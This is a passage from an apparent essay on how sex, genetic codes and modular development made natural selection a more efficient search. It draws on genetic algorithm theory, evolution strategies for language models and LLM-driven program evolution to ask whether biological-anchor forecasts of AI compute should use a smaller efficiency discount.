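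### Hox genes, Pax6 and flexible development

Animals as different as flies and mice use many of the same regulatory genes and signalling pathways to build their bodies. Biologists call this shared set the developmental toolkit.

Hox genes are the toolkit genes that give regions along the body their identity. In fruit flies, a mutation that activates the Hox gene *Antennapedia* in the head makes legs grow in place of antennae. Mutations that remove the activity of another Hox gene, *Ultrabithorax*, from one body segment can give the fly a second pair of wings. Similar changes appear to have occurred in crustacean evolution. In several crustacean groups, the front pairs of walking legs have become mouthparts, and *Ultrabithorax* is inactive in those segments. Experimenters have also turned walking legs into mouthparts in the small crustacean *Parhyale* by reducing the gene's activity.

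The gene *Pax6* has a similar role in eyes. Its fruit fly version is called *eyeless*, named for the effect of losing it. In 1995, Georg Halder and colleagues activated *eyeless* in the tissues that form a fly's wings, legs and antennae. Eyes grew there, with corneas, bristles, pigment and light-sensitive cells, and they responded electrically to light. The mouse version of the gene also produced fly eyes when activated in flies. The gene therefore starts eye development, while the fly's other genes determine what kind of eye forms.

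Extra eyes on its legs are no use to a fly, but the experiment is important because it changed the position of an eye while keeping the relationships between its parts. If the cornea, pigment and light-sensitive cells had each needed a separate mutation to appear in a new place, the chance of all three appearing there together would have been tiny.

Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart built their theory of facilitated variation around observations like these. They argue that animals have kept core processes almost unchanged for hundreds of millions of years, and that most new anatomy comes from using these processes at different times, in different places or in different amounts. Small genetic changes can then produce large changes in anatomy that still work, because the core processes adjust to each other.

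The standard example is a mutation that lengthens the bones of a limb. The animal doesn't need matching mutations for its muscles, nerves and blood vessels. Muscle cells migrate into the limb and arrange themselves around the bones. The embryo produces more nerve cells than it needs, and those that fail to connect to a muscle tend to die. Tissue that lacks oxygen releases signals that attract blood vessels. These mechanisms already adjust to accidents and differences in growth within each embryo, so they can also adjust to the effects of a mutation.

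Among Darwin's finches, species with deep, broad beaks make more of a signalling protein called BMP4 in the developing beak, and extra BMP4 also gives chicken embryos deeper, broader beaks. Parter and colleagues point out that many different mutations altering the amount of one such signal could change the beak's shape while leaving it usable.

These experiments show how development adjusts, but they don't measure how much that adjustment increases the share of useful mutations. That would require collecting mutants at random and counting how many have potentially useful forms. Nobody has such a count for animal bodies, but Parter and colleagues mention a small-scale version in *E. coli*. Bacteria with mutations in the DNA that controls their milk-sugar genes tended to combine two chemical signals in AND-like or OR-like ways rather than arbitrary ones.

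### Building brains

The human genome is much too small to contain a list of the brain's connections. In *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, De Domenico (2025) calculates that recording whether each possible pair of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons is connected would take 10²² bits. Listing only the 10¹⁴ or so connections that exist would still take about 10¹⁶ bits, and the genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. The genome therefore has to supply rules for growing connections, and chance and experience affect the result.

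Rules of this kind allow a few mutations to affect billions of neurons. The mouse cortex has about 14 million neurons and the human cortex about 16 billion, a roughly 1,100-fold difference. If the cells that produce neurons double in number each time they divide, about ten extra rounds of division would make up the difference. This calculation does not account for whatever else had to change for the larger cortex to work well.

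Much of the brain's toolkit is old. Hox genes give the segments of the vertebrate hindbrain their identities, and *Pax6* helps form the cortex as well as the eyes. Related genes of the *Otx* family help build the front of the brain in both flies and mammals, and the human versions have partly repaired the brains of mutant flies. In 2015, Lomax Boyd and colleagues compared human and chimpanzee versions of an enhancer that controls the signalling gene *FZD8*. Mouse embryos with the human version grew a larger cortex, which suggests that changes in existing enhancers contributed to human brain growth. New copies of genes probably contributed too.

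A brain can also use a new input without new wiring instructions. Mice normally have two kinds of colour-detecting pigment. In 2007, Gerald Jacobs and colleagues gave mice a third, from humans, and some of them learned to distinguish colours that ordinary mice cannot. The change to one gene was useful immediately because the mouse's brain could already learn from differences between the signals it received. This was a fairly simple extension of an existing sense, though. Nobody knows how many mutations language or abstract reasoning took to evolve, or how much the toolkit reduced that number.

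### Modules without selection for evolvability

Gene duplication can produce modules by accident. Suppose a gene has one switch for the fins and another for the brain, and a copying error duplicates the gene with both switches. One copy can then lose its fin switch and the other its brain switch. Neither loss is harmful, because the other copy still works in that organ. The animal now needs both copies, and a mutation in either one affects only one organ. Zebrafish have two copies of the gene *engrailed1*, one active in the developing pectoral fins and the other in part of the nervous system. Mice have a single copy that does both jobs.

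Drift may create separate switches within a single gene. In 2005, Allan Force, Lynch and colleagues described how nearly neutral mutations could turn one shared switch into two specialised ones. This process resembles the constructive neutral evolution discussed earlier and would make gene regulation more modular without selection for either immediate benefits or evolvability. Adaptation can also limit pleiotropy. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* reports simulations in which 1,296 of 1,368 networks were significantly more modular than random networks with the same number of connections.

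Kirschner and Gerhart's core processes also have immediate benefits. An embryo whose nerves and blood vessels adjust to its bones is more likely to survive an injury or an unusual temperature. This survival advantage is enough to explain why selection would favour flexible development. Lineages that had it may also have diversified more. If so, most of the gain in evolvability was a by-product, and lineage selection added to it later.

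### Regulation or proteins?

Proponents of the toolkit have often claimed that animal anatomy evolves mainly through regulatory changes, because changes to proteins have too many side effects (pleiotropy). Hopi Hoekstra and Jerry Coyne disputed this in 2007. By then, researchers had documented many more adaptive changes in proteins than in regulatory DNA. Several of the most prominent regulatory cases involved the loss of a trait, and nobody had yet found the stickleback mutation. Hoekstra and Coyne also pointed out that changes to proteins can avoid pleiotropy. Duplicate genes can split the original gene's functions between them, cells can make different proteins from the same gene, and some proteins are active in only one tissue.

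Later evidence strengthened the case for regulation without settling the general dispute. The discovery of *Pel* supplied the missing mutation. In 2012, Felicity Jones and colleagues compared the genomes of 21 sticklebacks from marine and freshwater populations to find regions that had repeatedly changed in the same way. Only about 17% of these regions contained consistent changes to proteins, while about 41% contained no coding DNA. In a 2008 survey of known cases, David Stern and Virginie Orgogozo had found that regulatory changes accounted for a larger share of differences in anatomy than in physiology. However, such surveys depend on what researchers look for, and changes to proteins are usually easier to identify.

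Even Hox proteins can change. Insects have no legs on their abdomens partly because their *Ultrabithorax* protein evolved to suppress limbs more strongly. Different body parts can also share switches. Many enhancers active in the limbs of mouse embryos are also active in the developing genitals, which may be why snakes have kept some of these sequences despite losing their legs. Both findings are compatible with the argument for evolvability, which requires that many mutations have limited side effects, whether they are in switches or in proteins.

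### Forms that a toolkit makes hard to reach

The more later development depends on an early process, the harder it is to change that process without damage. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, call this dependence generative entrenchment. It helps explain why toolkits last so long, and it means they also limit what can evolve.

The fixed number of neck vertebrae in mammals is a likely example. Hox genes help determine where the neck ends and the ribs begin. Frietson Galis and colleagues found that human fetuses with a rib on the seventh neck vertebra, a sign that this boundary has shifted, often have other serious abnormalities and seldom survive. Birds have Hox genes too, but their number of neck vertebrae isn't fixed, so the constraint depends on how mammals use the toolkit.

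Adult centipedes have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, depending on the species, but the number of pairs is almost always odd. This may be because the embryo forms most of its segments two at a time, as happens in at least one species. A centipede with 22 pairs of legs would presumably walk as well as one with 21 or 23, but selection cannot favour a form that development almost never produces.

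## Recombination and evolved encodings in computer search

A genetic algorithm is a search program modelled on natural selection. Its user can switch off recombination, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many more trials the search then needs. Biologists can rarely remove one of the features that help evolution search without changing something else.

A typical genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, often written as strings of 0s and 1s. It scores each string, chooses parents, and makes new strings by mutation and crossover. Crossover is the computer's version of recombination: a child takes some positions from one parent and the rest from the other. The encoding is the rule that turns a string into a solution, such as a timetable or an electronic circuit, so it corresponds to the genotype–phenotype map. Researchers usually compare searches by their number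 of evaluations, or times a string is scored, because scoring tends to take much longer than making new strings.

### The Royal Road experiments

In the early 1990s, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed testing genetic algorithms on landscapes with known features. One of these, R1, was meant to suit crossover perfectly. It divides a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. A block earns eight points if all its bits are 1, and nothing otherwise. Crossover should be able to combine completed blocks from two different strings into one.

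Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, ran each method 200 times and also calculated how well an ideal genetic algorithm could do:

| Method | Average evaluations to complete R1 |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Two hill climbers that accept only improvements | No success within 256,000 |
| Idealised genetic algorithm (calculated) | About 700 |

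Random-mutation hill climbing keeps one string, flips a random bit and undoes the change only if the score falls. It was ten times faster than the genetic algorithm. Because it accepts changes that leave the score the same, it can drift across the flat parts of the landscape, much as a population drifts through a neutral network. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, say the other two hill climbers failed because they could not do this.

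Hitchhiking slowed the genetic algorithm. When a string completed a block, its descendants quickly took over the population, and any 0s it had elsewhere spread with them. Crossover then had little variation to combine, since most strings were close relatives.

The hill climber needs about 301 evaluations to complete a single block. Later blocks take longer because it wastes mutations on blocks that are already complete. With one block left, only one mutation in eight falls in the right place. The expected total is:

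301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,550

The idealised algorithm draws a new random string each time and saves any new block it finds. Each string tests all eight blocks at once, and a given block is complete with probability 1/256, so finding all eight takes about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 700, strings on average. This is a limit and not a usable method, because it requires knowing in advance which blocks matter.

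Mitchell and colleagues then designed a 128-bit landscape with smaller rewards, so that no string would take over so quickly. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber completed their first blocks about equally fast, but the genetic algorithm assembled pairs and groups of four much faster. It also succeeded in assembling a group of four in about twice as many runs as the hill climber did. Neither method completed half of the string within a million evaluations.

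### Landscapes where crossover provably helps

Crossover helps even on OneMax, a very simple landscape where the score is the number of 1s in a string of bits. In *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, Sudholt (2014) proved that adding crossover makes a broad class of genetic algorithms at least twice as fast as any search that uses only standard mutation. For a string of 1,000 bits, the main terms of the runtime formulas are about 9,400 evaluations with crossover and 18,800 with mutation alone.

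The gain comes from mutations that repair one bit and spoil another. Such a mutation doesn't change the score, so the population can keep both the mutant and its parent. The two differ at two positions, and a child that takes each position from a random parent has a one-in-four chance of getting both good bits.

A factor of two is tiny compared with the 4,000-fold advantage in MacKay's model, but MacKay counted generations of a large population, whereas Sudholt counts individual evaluations. Sudholt also describes an idealised algorithm that always crosses equally fit strings from independent lineages. Each crossover can then gain about √n good bits in a string of n bits, the same square-root scaling as in MacKay's model. Real genetic algorithms can't achieve this because the strings they cross are usually related.

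How the algorithm chooses parents can also matter more than crossover. Sudholt cites proofs that one classic genetic algorithm takes exponential time on OneMax with or without crossover, unless its population is large. That algorithm gives each string offspring in proportion to its score. A string with 501 ones therefore has only 0.2% more offspring than one with 500, a difference too small for selection to overcome chance.

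Crossover has a much larger advantage on the "jump" functions, where the score rises with the number of 1s until only k zeros remain, then drops sharply and recovers only when every bit is 1. A search therefore has to cross a valley k mutations wide.

Standard mutation flips each bit with probability 1/n. To cross the valley in one step it must flip exactly the k remaining zeros, which happens about once in e × nᵏ attempts (e is about 2.7). Crossover can do it differently. With n = 10 and k = 2, suppose the parents are:

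1111111100
0011111111

The two parents differ at four positions, and a child inherits the 1 at all four with probability 1/16. In general, two parents with k zeros each and none in common produce the best string with probability 1/4ᵏ, however long the string is.

Such parents are hard to get. Crossover can't repair a zero that both parents have in the same position, and in a population of close relatives most zeros are in the same positions. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, explain that Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener avoided this problem in the first proof of crossover's advantage by using crossover unrealistically rarely. This gave mutation time to diversify the population.

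In *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity*, Dang, Friedrich and colleagues (2016) analysed algorithms that use crossover often. Some of these algorithms preserve diversity, for example by breaking ties in favour of strings that differ from the others. In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, Opris and Antipov (2026) showed that choosing the two most different strings as parents also helps preserve diversity. Mutation increases the greatest distance between any two strings, and crossover creates more pairs at that distance, so the population is less likely to lose its diversity again.

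The table compares how the expected number of evaluations grows. The last column ignores constant factors, so only the large differences mean anything.

| Method | Growth | n = 1,000, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | nᵏ | 10¹² |
| Crossover, no special measures | nᵏ⁻¹ | 10⁹ |
| Crossover between the most different parents | k × 4ᵏ × n log n | 10⁷ |
| Crossover, with ties broken to maximise differences | n log n + nk log k + 4ᵏ | 10⁴ |

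The figures for crossover are upper limits. According to Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, experiments suggest that ordinary genetic algorithms are much faster than the second row implies.

On other landscapes, search takes exponential time with mutation alone but polynomial time with crossover. *Crossover Can Guarantee Exponential Speed-Ups in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023) describes one such landscape, designed by Jansen and Wegener, on which a genetic algorithm needs at most about n⁴ evaluations. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) explains that selection on this landscape favours strings with one long run of 1s covering two-thirds of their length. If one parent's run is at the left end and the other's is at the right, crossover with a single cut in the middle can produce the optimal string, which is all 1s.

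Crossover can help even when the parts it combines don't contribute independently to fitness. In *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem*, Watson built a problem in which the value of each block depends on the others. Mutation alone faces an exponential number of local peaks, but recombination always has an uphill path. Crossover does require different parents and parts that it can move without breaking. Theorists designed these landscapes to have such parts, so the proofs show how large crossover's advantage can be but don't establish its usual size.

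### Encodings that grow a network from a rule

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. The most obvious way to evolve one is with a direct encoding, which lists the strength of every connection separately. An indirect encoding instead specifies a compact rule for producing the connections, as a genome does for a brain.

*A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) presented HyperNEAT, an influential indirect encoding. HyperNEAT gives each unit in a large neural network a position in space and evolves a smaller network that takes the positions of two units and outputs the strength of their connection. A single mutation in the smaller network can therefore change a whole pattern of connections, for example by making the left side mirror the right. One large network produced this way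 had more than eight million connections.

HyperNEAT works best when the problem is regular, meaning that similar solutions work in different parts of it. Clune, Stanley and colleagues compared it with two direct encodings on three kinds of problem in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*. HyperNEAT's advantage increased with regularity, but its preference for regular patterns made it harder to produce exceptions for individual connections. A hybrid that started with HyperNEAT and then adjusted individual connections matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and outperformed it on those with some irregularity. Developmental toolkits involve a similar trade-off between producing regular patterns easily and making exceptions to them.

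A compact encoding can also give a network useful abilities before it starts learning. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to generate the 600,000 connection strengths of a larger one that recognises handwritten digits. The small network had about 2,000 adjustable numbers, a 322-fold compression. The larger network recognised 94% of digits without further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, it recognised 79%.

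In a test with colour photographs, compression gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. It somewhat slowed the digit network in learning to recognise clothing, but it helped when the researchers reused the early layers of the photograph network to read house numbers. A good compact rule is evidently useful mainly for problems that share structure with the one that shaped it, as Parter and colleagues found for modules.

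Shuvaev and colleagues copied the idea of a genome, but for efficiency they trained both networks by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, rather than by natural selection. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (2023) notes that others have also used gradient-based methods to optimise indirect encodings.

### One score or a direction for every parameter

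A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths. The gradient shows how much a small increase in each parameter would improve or worsen the score, for all the parameters at once. Backpropagation calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network two more times. Gradient descent then adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves the score.

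An evolution strategy gets much less information from each trial. It adds small random changes to all the parameters, runs the network and records one score. After several trials, it averages the changes, giving more weight to those that scored well, and moves the parameters in that direction.

Suppose that all d parameters matter equally and the landscape near the optimum is a smooth bowl. Averaging N random trials gives the true gradient plus random errors in every direction. With the best step size, one such step makes roughly this fraction of the progress of a step along the true gradient:

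N / (N + d)

With a million parameters and 100 trials, the fraction is about 1 in 10,000. Getting half as far as the gradient would take a million trials. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while backpropagation still takes only about as much computation as two extra runs.

Progress depends on the effective number of parameters rather than the total number. The effective number is the number of independent directions in which a change noticeably affects the score. If only 1,000 combinations of the million parameters matter, random errors in the other directions do no harm, so we can replace d with 1,000. With 100 trials, the search then achieves about 9% of the gradient's progress.

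Evolution strategies scale poorly, which is one reason to combine evolution with a compact encoding. *Behaviour Distillation* (2024) gives this as the motivation for indirect encodings. If every parameter mattered equally within each network, 100 trials would achieve about 1/6,000 of the gradient's progress when evolving the digit network directly, and about 1/21 when evolving the small network that generates it.

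Following a gradient can lead to a local optimum, and it requires a score that changes smoothly with the parameters. A pass-or-fail test of a program has no useful gradient, so a search has to use the results of trials in some other way.

### Evolution strategies for language models

In 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues found in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that evolution strategies can work very well for fine-tuning language models with billions of parameters, although the formula suggests they should be hopeless for models of that size. Fine-tuning adapts a model that has already learned from a large body of text. At each step the researchers made only 30 randomly altered copies of the model, while earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with no more than a few million parameters.

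They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result. To make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, a model could answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared it with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which sample answers from the model and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models:

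| Model and number of parameters | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven, even though the researchers tuned reinforcement learning's settings separately for each model and used the same settings for every evolution run. But Countdown is only one kind of puzzle, and the margin was sometimes small.

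If all seven billion parameters of the largest Qwen model had mattered equally, 30 trials would have achieved about four billionths of the gradient's progress. The effective number of parameters must have been far smaller, probably because of pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining had already taught the model arithmetic and language, so fine-tuning only had to adjust how the model used them.

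Reinforcement learning is also a weaker baseline than ordinary gradient descent. It uses gradients, but it often gets only one score for a whole answer and has to estimate how each word affected that score. The result therefore doesn't show that random trials can match an exact gradient.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, sped up evolution strategies by making each trial faster rather than by reducing the number of trials. Changing every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 table of parameters independently takes a million random numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, can fill the same table from only 2,000, by multiplying a random column by a random row. It trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than a straightforward evolution strategy when the population was large, and was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. *EGGROLL, Unrolled*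 (2026), which tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, finds that for wide tables these simpler changes retain nearly all the sampling efficiency of independent ones.

Evolution strategies are particularly useful when a gradient is awkward to define. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used one to train models to judge whether they know an answer. The score is based on comparing a model's answer to a question with its separate answer about what it knows, and an evolution strategy can use that score directly.

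Search from scratch is much harder. A large network with random parameters would answer a Countdown puzzle with gibberish, and all 30 altered copies would almost certainly score zero, so selection would have no differences to act on. Pretraining avoids this by scoring the model's prediction of each successive piece of text, which gives useful feedback long before the model can solve a puzzle. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain language models that calculate only with whole numbers and are difficult to train by gradient descent. This shows that an evolution strategy can pretrain a language model, but not that it can do so with as little compute as gradient descent.

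### Language models that propose the variations

Programmers can also keep selection but replace random mutation. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes, an automatic test scores the new programs, and the best go into later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes these mutations as "not random character flips", because the model takes the code's syntax into account and can follow advice from a human expert.

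Several later systems work in the same way. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used one to find new bounds on how many 1s a table can contain without including a forbidden pattern. The language model needed no training on that problem.

Most comparisons are between these systems. *TurboEvolve* (2026), for example, compares its method with three others at equal cost, but could not rerun AlphaEvolve because it has no public version. Such comparisons don't show how much better a language model's proposals are than random changes.

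An experiment that Joel Lehman and colleagues reported in 2022 addresses this on a small scale. They put between one and five bugs in a short program and measured how often a single mutation repaired it. The success rate of conventional random mutations fell roughly exponentially with the number of bugs, reaching zero at five. A language model trained on code changes did much better and got noticeably worse only at the fifth bug. The model could make several coordinated changes at once, whereas random mutation had to produce them all by chance.

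The model's knowledge also affects how many of its proposals are useful. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested a system with and without a step that searches the scientific literature. When the task was to predict the properties of molecules, 24% of the final candidates beat the starting program without the search, compared with 100% with it. The best score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without the search and to 0.815 with it. The search mattered less in a second test, on packing circles, where every final candidate beat the starting program either way.

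These systems keep some of the features that help evolution search. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes several that divide their programs into "islands" with occasional migration, which helps preserve diversity. Some also show the language model several successful programs at once. The model can then combine their ideas, as crossover would, but it can also rewrite the pieces to fit together. AgenticEvolve itself also lets the model run experiments before it submits a program for scoring, whereas biological evolution has no way to test a mutation before an organism has to live with it.

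Random variation is still useful in these searches. In *ImprovEvolve* (2026), the evolved programs use basin-hopping, a classical method that repeatedly makes a random jump and then climbs to the nearest peak. Adding it to the language model's search gave better solutions.

Counting only the language model's proposals can understate how many trials such a search uses. In *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, an AlphaEvolve-style search made 20 proposals per problem, but each proposed program could make up to 1,000 trials of its own, for a total of up to 20,000. On the problems in three and four dimensions, the best program still scored only 0.745 out of 1.

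Generating the proposals also takes a lot of computation. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word does about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per word, so a 5,000-word proposal takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate. A random mutation takes almost no computation by comparison. The language model's guesses are good because it was pretrained on programs and mathematics that people had written, and a count of evaluations includes neither the pretraining computation nor the human work behind that text.

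## Does evolved evolvability justify a smaller efficiency discount?

Crossover and a good encoding can save a computer search many trials, and evolution had its own versions of both. Some forecasters divide the evolution anchor by an efficiency discount because they expect engineers to waste less than evolution did. If evolution wasted less than these forecasters think, their discount may be too large.

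### The argument and its premises

The case for a smaller discount needs five premises:

1. Forecasters divide the evolution anchor by the factor by which engineers search more efficiently than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom do this explicitly.
2. They estimate that factor by comparing engineers with mutation-only search. This is an inference from their use of words such as "blind".
3. Sex, the genetic code and modular development made natural selection more efficient than mutation-only search. Experiments and models support this, but they disagree widely about how much more efficient.
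4. Evolution already had these aids while animals' nervous systems were doing the computation that the anchor counts. This is an inference from the ages of the aids.
5. Engineers can't gain as much by copying the aids. This too is an inference.

If all five are true, engineers have a smaller advantage over real evolution than forecasters suppose, and the discount should shrink.

Cotra, Shulman and Bostrom, and Yudkowsky don't make this argument. Eric Baum came close to making it in the 2004 book *What is Thought?*, sixteen years before Cotra's report. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the main passages. Baum guessed that about 10³⁵ creatures had lived in the search that led to humans. That many trials would be enough to test every string of up to about 116 bits, but Baum put the program in human DNA at 80 million bits. A hypothetical algorithm that needed only n⁴ trials to find the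 best program of n bits would need about 4 × 10³¹ trials for a program of that size, which is within Baum's estimate of 10³⁵. Baum picked the fourth power for illustration, so the fit isn't evidence of how efficient evolution was.

Baum then suggested that evolution had "learned better how to learn as it went along". Once genes such as *eyeless* existed, mutations could rearrange meaningful units instead of changing DNA letters blindly, for example by lengthening the legs or scaling up the brain. Sex also sped up the search. Baum thought that introns might be positioned so that crossover would swap whole working blocks of a gene, an idea that was controversial at the time.

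Two readers of the book treat evolution's achievement as computationally demanding to match, though neither works out an efficiency discount. Palermo expects that general intelligence will probably take a massive computational search with several levels of learning to learn. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, found that even a crude estimate of nature's computation led to a "pessimistic prognosis for AI".

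### Choosing the right comparison

The correct discount compares engineers with evolution as it happened. Someone who starts from mutation-only search has to correct for evolution's aids:

discount = engineers' advantage over mutation-only search / evolution's advantage over mutation-only search

With the invented advantages used earlier, 10¹⁰ for engineers and 10³ for evolution, the discount is 10⁷ and the forecast requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP.

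We can check this by imagining evolution without sex and the other aids. It would have needed 10⁴⁴ FLOP, and dividing that by the engineers' full advantage of 10¹⁰ gives 10³⁴ again. Dividing 10⁴¹ by 10¹⁰ would be a mistake because it counts the savings from the aids twice, once in the lower total and once in the discount.

Engineers can also use the aids themselves, which changes the answer:

| What the forecaster's 10¹⁰ measures | Extra gain from copying evolution's aids | Correct discount | Requirement in FLOP |
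|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over mutation-only search | None | 10⁷ | 10³⁴ |
| Advantage over mutation-only search | 10 | 10⁸ | 10³³ |
| Advantage over mutation-only search | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10³¹ |
| Advantage over evolution as it happened | Already included | 10¹⁰ | 10³¹ |

In the third row, the engineers gain exactly as much from the aids as evolution did, so the correction disappears. This could happen, since anyone can add crossover or a compact encoding to a program. But the engineers' existing methods may already provide some of the same gain. Recombination helps mainly by letting many parts of a genome improve in parallel, and a gradient already improves all of a network's parameters in parallel. A team that uses gradients might therefore gain little from adding crossover. The second row is a guess at such a case.

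The size of the correction also matters, and the thousandfold figure is invented. In Cooper's experiment with *E. coli*, recombination increased the gain in fitness by between a tenth and a third. If the same ratio applied to all of evolution, the correction would be a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, which is too small to matter to a forecast. MacKay's square-root result gives a factor of 4,000 for a genome of 10⁸ bits, but only under ideal conditions. Nobody has a comparable figure for modular development, so the true correction could be larger.

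Dependence between mutations limits how much recombination can help. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. If a complex organ needs ten such mutations, each useless until the one before it is common, they take roughly 8,750 generations to spread, plus the time waiting for them to arise. Recombination can help other traits evolve during that time, but it can't make these ten mutations spread at once.

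Even a thousandfold correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the discount, since Shulman and Bostrom's examples of possible savings range from 10⁵ to 10²⁵. In a forecast based on the anchor alone, a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about three to five years, depending on how fast effective computation grows.

### Which comparison forecasters make

Some of the language does suggest search by mutation alone. Shulman and Bostrom write of "blind evolutionary processes", and *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report, refers to "the blind chance of evolution". Slides for Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrast human planning and foresight with a process in which "random mutation" explores nearby improvements. That contrast omits recombination, though slides leave out a great deal.

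Shulman and Bostrom cite MacKay's calculations of natural selection's power both with and without sex. They admit that they have no good basis for estimating the efficiency savings, so their paper contains no mutation-only calculation to correct. Yudkowsky describes the process that engineers have to beat as "point mutation, random recombination, and statistical selection". That baseline already includes recombination, so the fact that sex speeds adaptation gives him no reason to lower his estimate of the engineers' advantage.

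Nobody can have based a usable discount on a comparison between engineers and blind sampling. The engineers' advantage would be so large that dividing 10⁴¹ FLOP by it would leave far less than one operation.

The second premise is therefore the weakest as a description of published forecasts. It may still describe how some people arrive at an intuitive discount, since someone who thinks evolution is little more than luck will tend to guess a large one. The evidence on sex and development is a reason for that person to guess a smaller one.

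### The age of evolution's aids

The anchor counts computation "since the first neurons", as Epoch AI, a research group, puts it. Most of evolution's aids are older than that, or about as old:

| Feature | Approximate age | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic code | More than 3.5 billion years | Bacteria, plants and animals share it, so their last common ancestor must have had it |
| Sex | More than 1 billion years | Fossils of the red alga *Bangiomorpha* seem to show sexual reproduction |
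| First neurons | Between 600 million and 1 billion years | Estimates differ; Ahuja and Schmidt give Cotra's starting point as 1 billion |
| Animal toolkit | At least 550 million years, with some parts older | Flies and mice share Hox genes and *Pax6*, so their common ancestor had versions of them |

These dates are rough. Shulman dates the earliest fossils of life to 3.8 billion years ago and the Cambrian explosion, when many of the major animal groups appear in the fossil record, to 580 million years ago. Geologists now usually put the explosion closer to 540 million years ago. The table omits neutral networks because they follow largely from chemistry and are as old as the molecules.

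The toolkit is the only doubtful case, since parts of it may have taken shape after the first neurons. Cotra multiplies a constant rate of computation by the time since neurons appeared. If they appeared 600 million years ago and the toolkit reached its modern form 50 million years later, only about 8% of the counted computation came before that. If neurons are a billion years old and the toolkit only 550 million, the share is 45%, and excluding even that much would change the total by less than a factor of two. The real share was probably smaller in either case, because there were presumably fewer animals early on.

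Evolution may also have kept improving its search afterwards. In the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), a researcher argues that connections between genes evolve in the same way neural networks learn, so evolution can get better at evolving. Suppose the search suddenly became ten times faster halfway through the period. Rerunning it at the higher speed throughout would take 55% as long as the original, because the second half produced most of the progress. Such improvements therefore change the anchor by no more than about a factor of two, unless they came very late.

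The fourth premise therefore holds up well. Animals with neurons evolved with the code and sex already in place, and with the toolkit for most of that time, so the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP already reflects their help. If sex halved the time brains took to evolve, it also halved the computation Cotra counted. A forecaster who compares the computation engineers would need with this total doesn't have to correct further for evolution's efficiency.

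### The cost of finding the encoding

By the same dates, life spent about three billion years producing cells, a genetic code and the beginnings of the toolkit. None of this involved neurons, so the anchor's 10⁴¹ doesn't include the computation it took. Shulman and Bostrom mention in a footnote that Baum saw the organisation of the genome as a valuable representation for evolutionary search. They add that the AI researcher Shane Legg used the late arrival of nervous systems to argue the other way, that people could repeat evolution's progress much faster and with less computation.

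Bacteria and other single-celled organisms without a nucleus illustrate how much the missing computation could matter. William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that about 1.7 × 10³⁰ of these cells form each year. At that rate, roughly 5 × 10³⁹ would form over three billion years. If testing each cell took one operation, the total would be 5% of the evolution anchor. At 1,000 operations per cell, it would be 50 times the anchor. The calculation shows only that neurons may not account for most of the search. It doesn't estimate how much computation it takes to find a good encoding, because selection among most of those cells only favored better bacteria.

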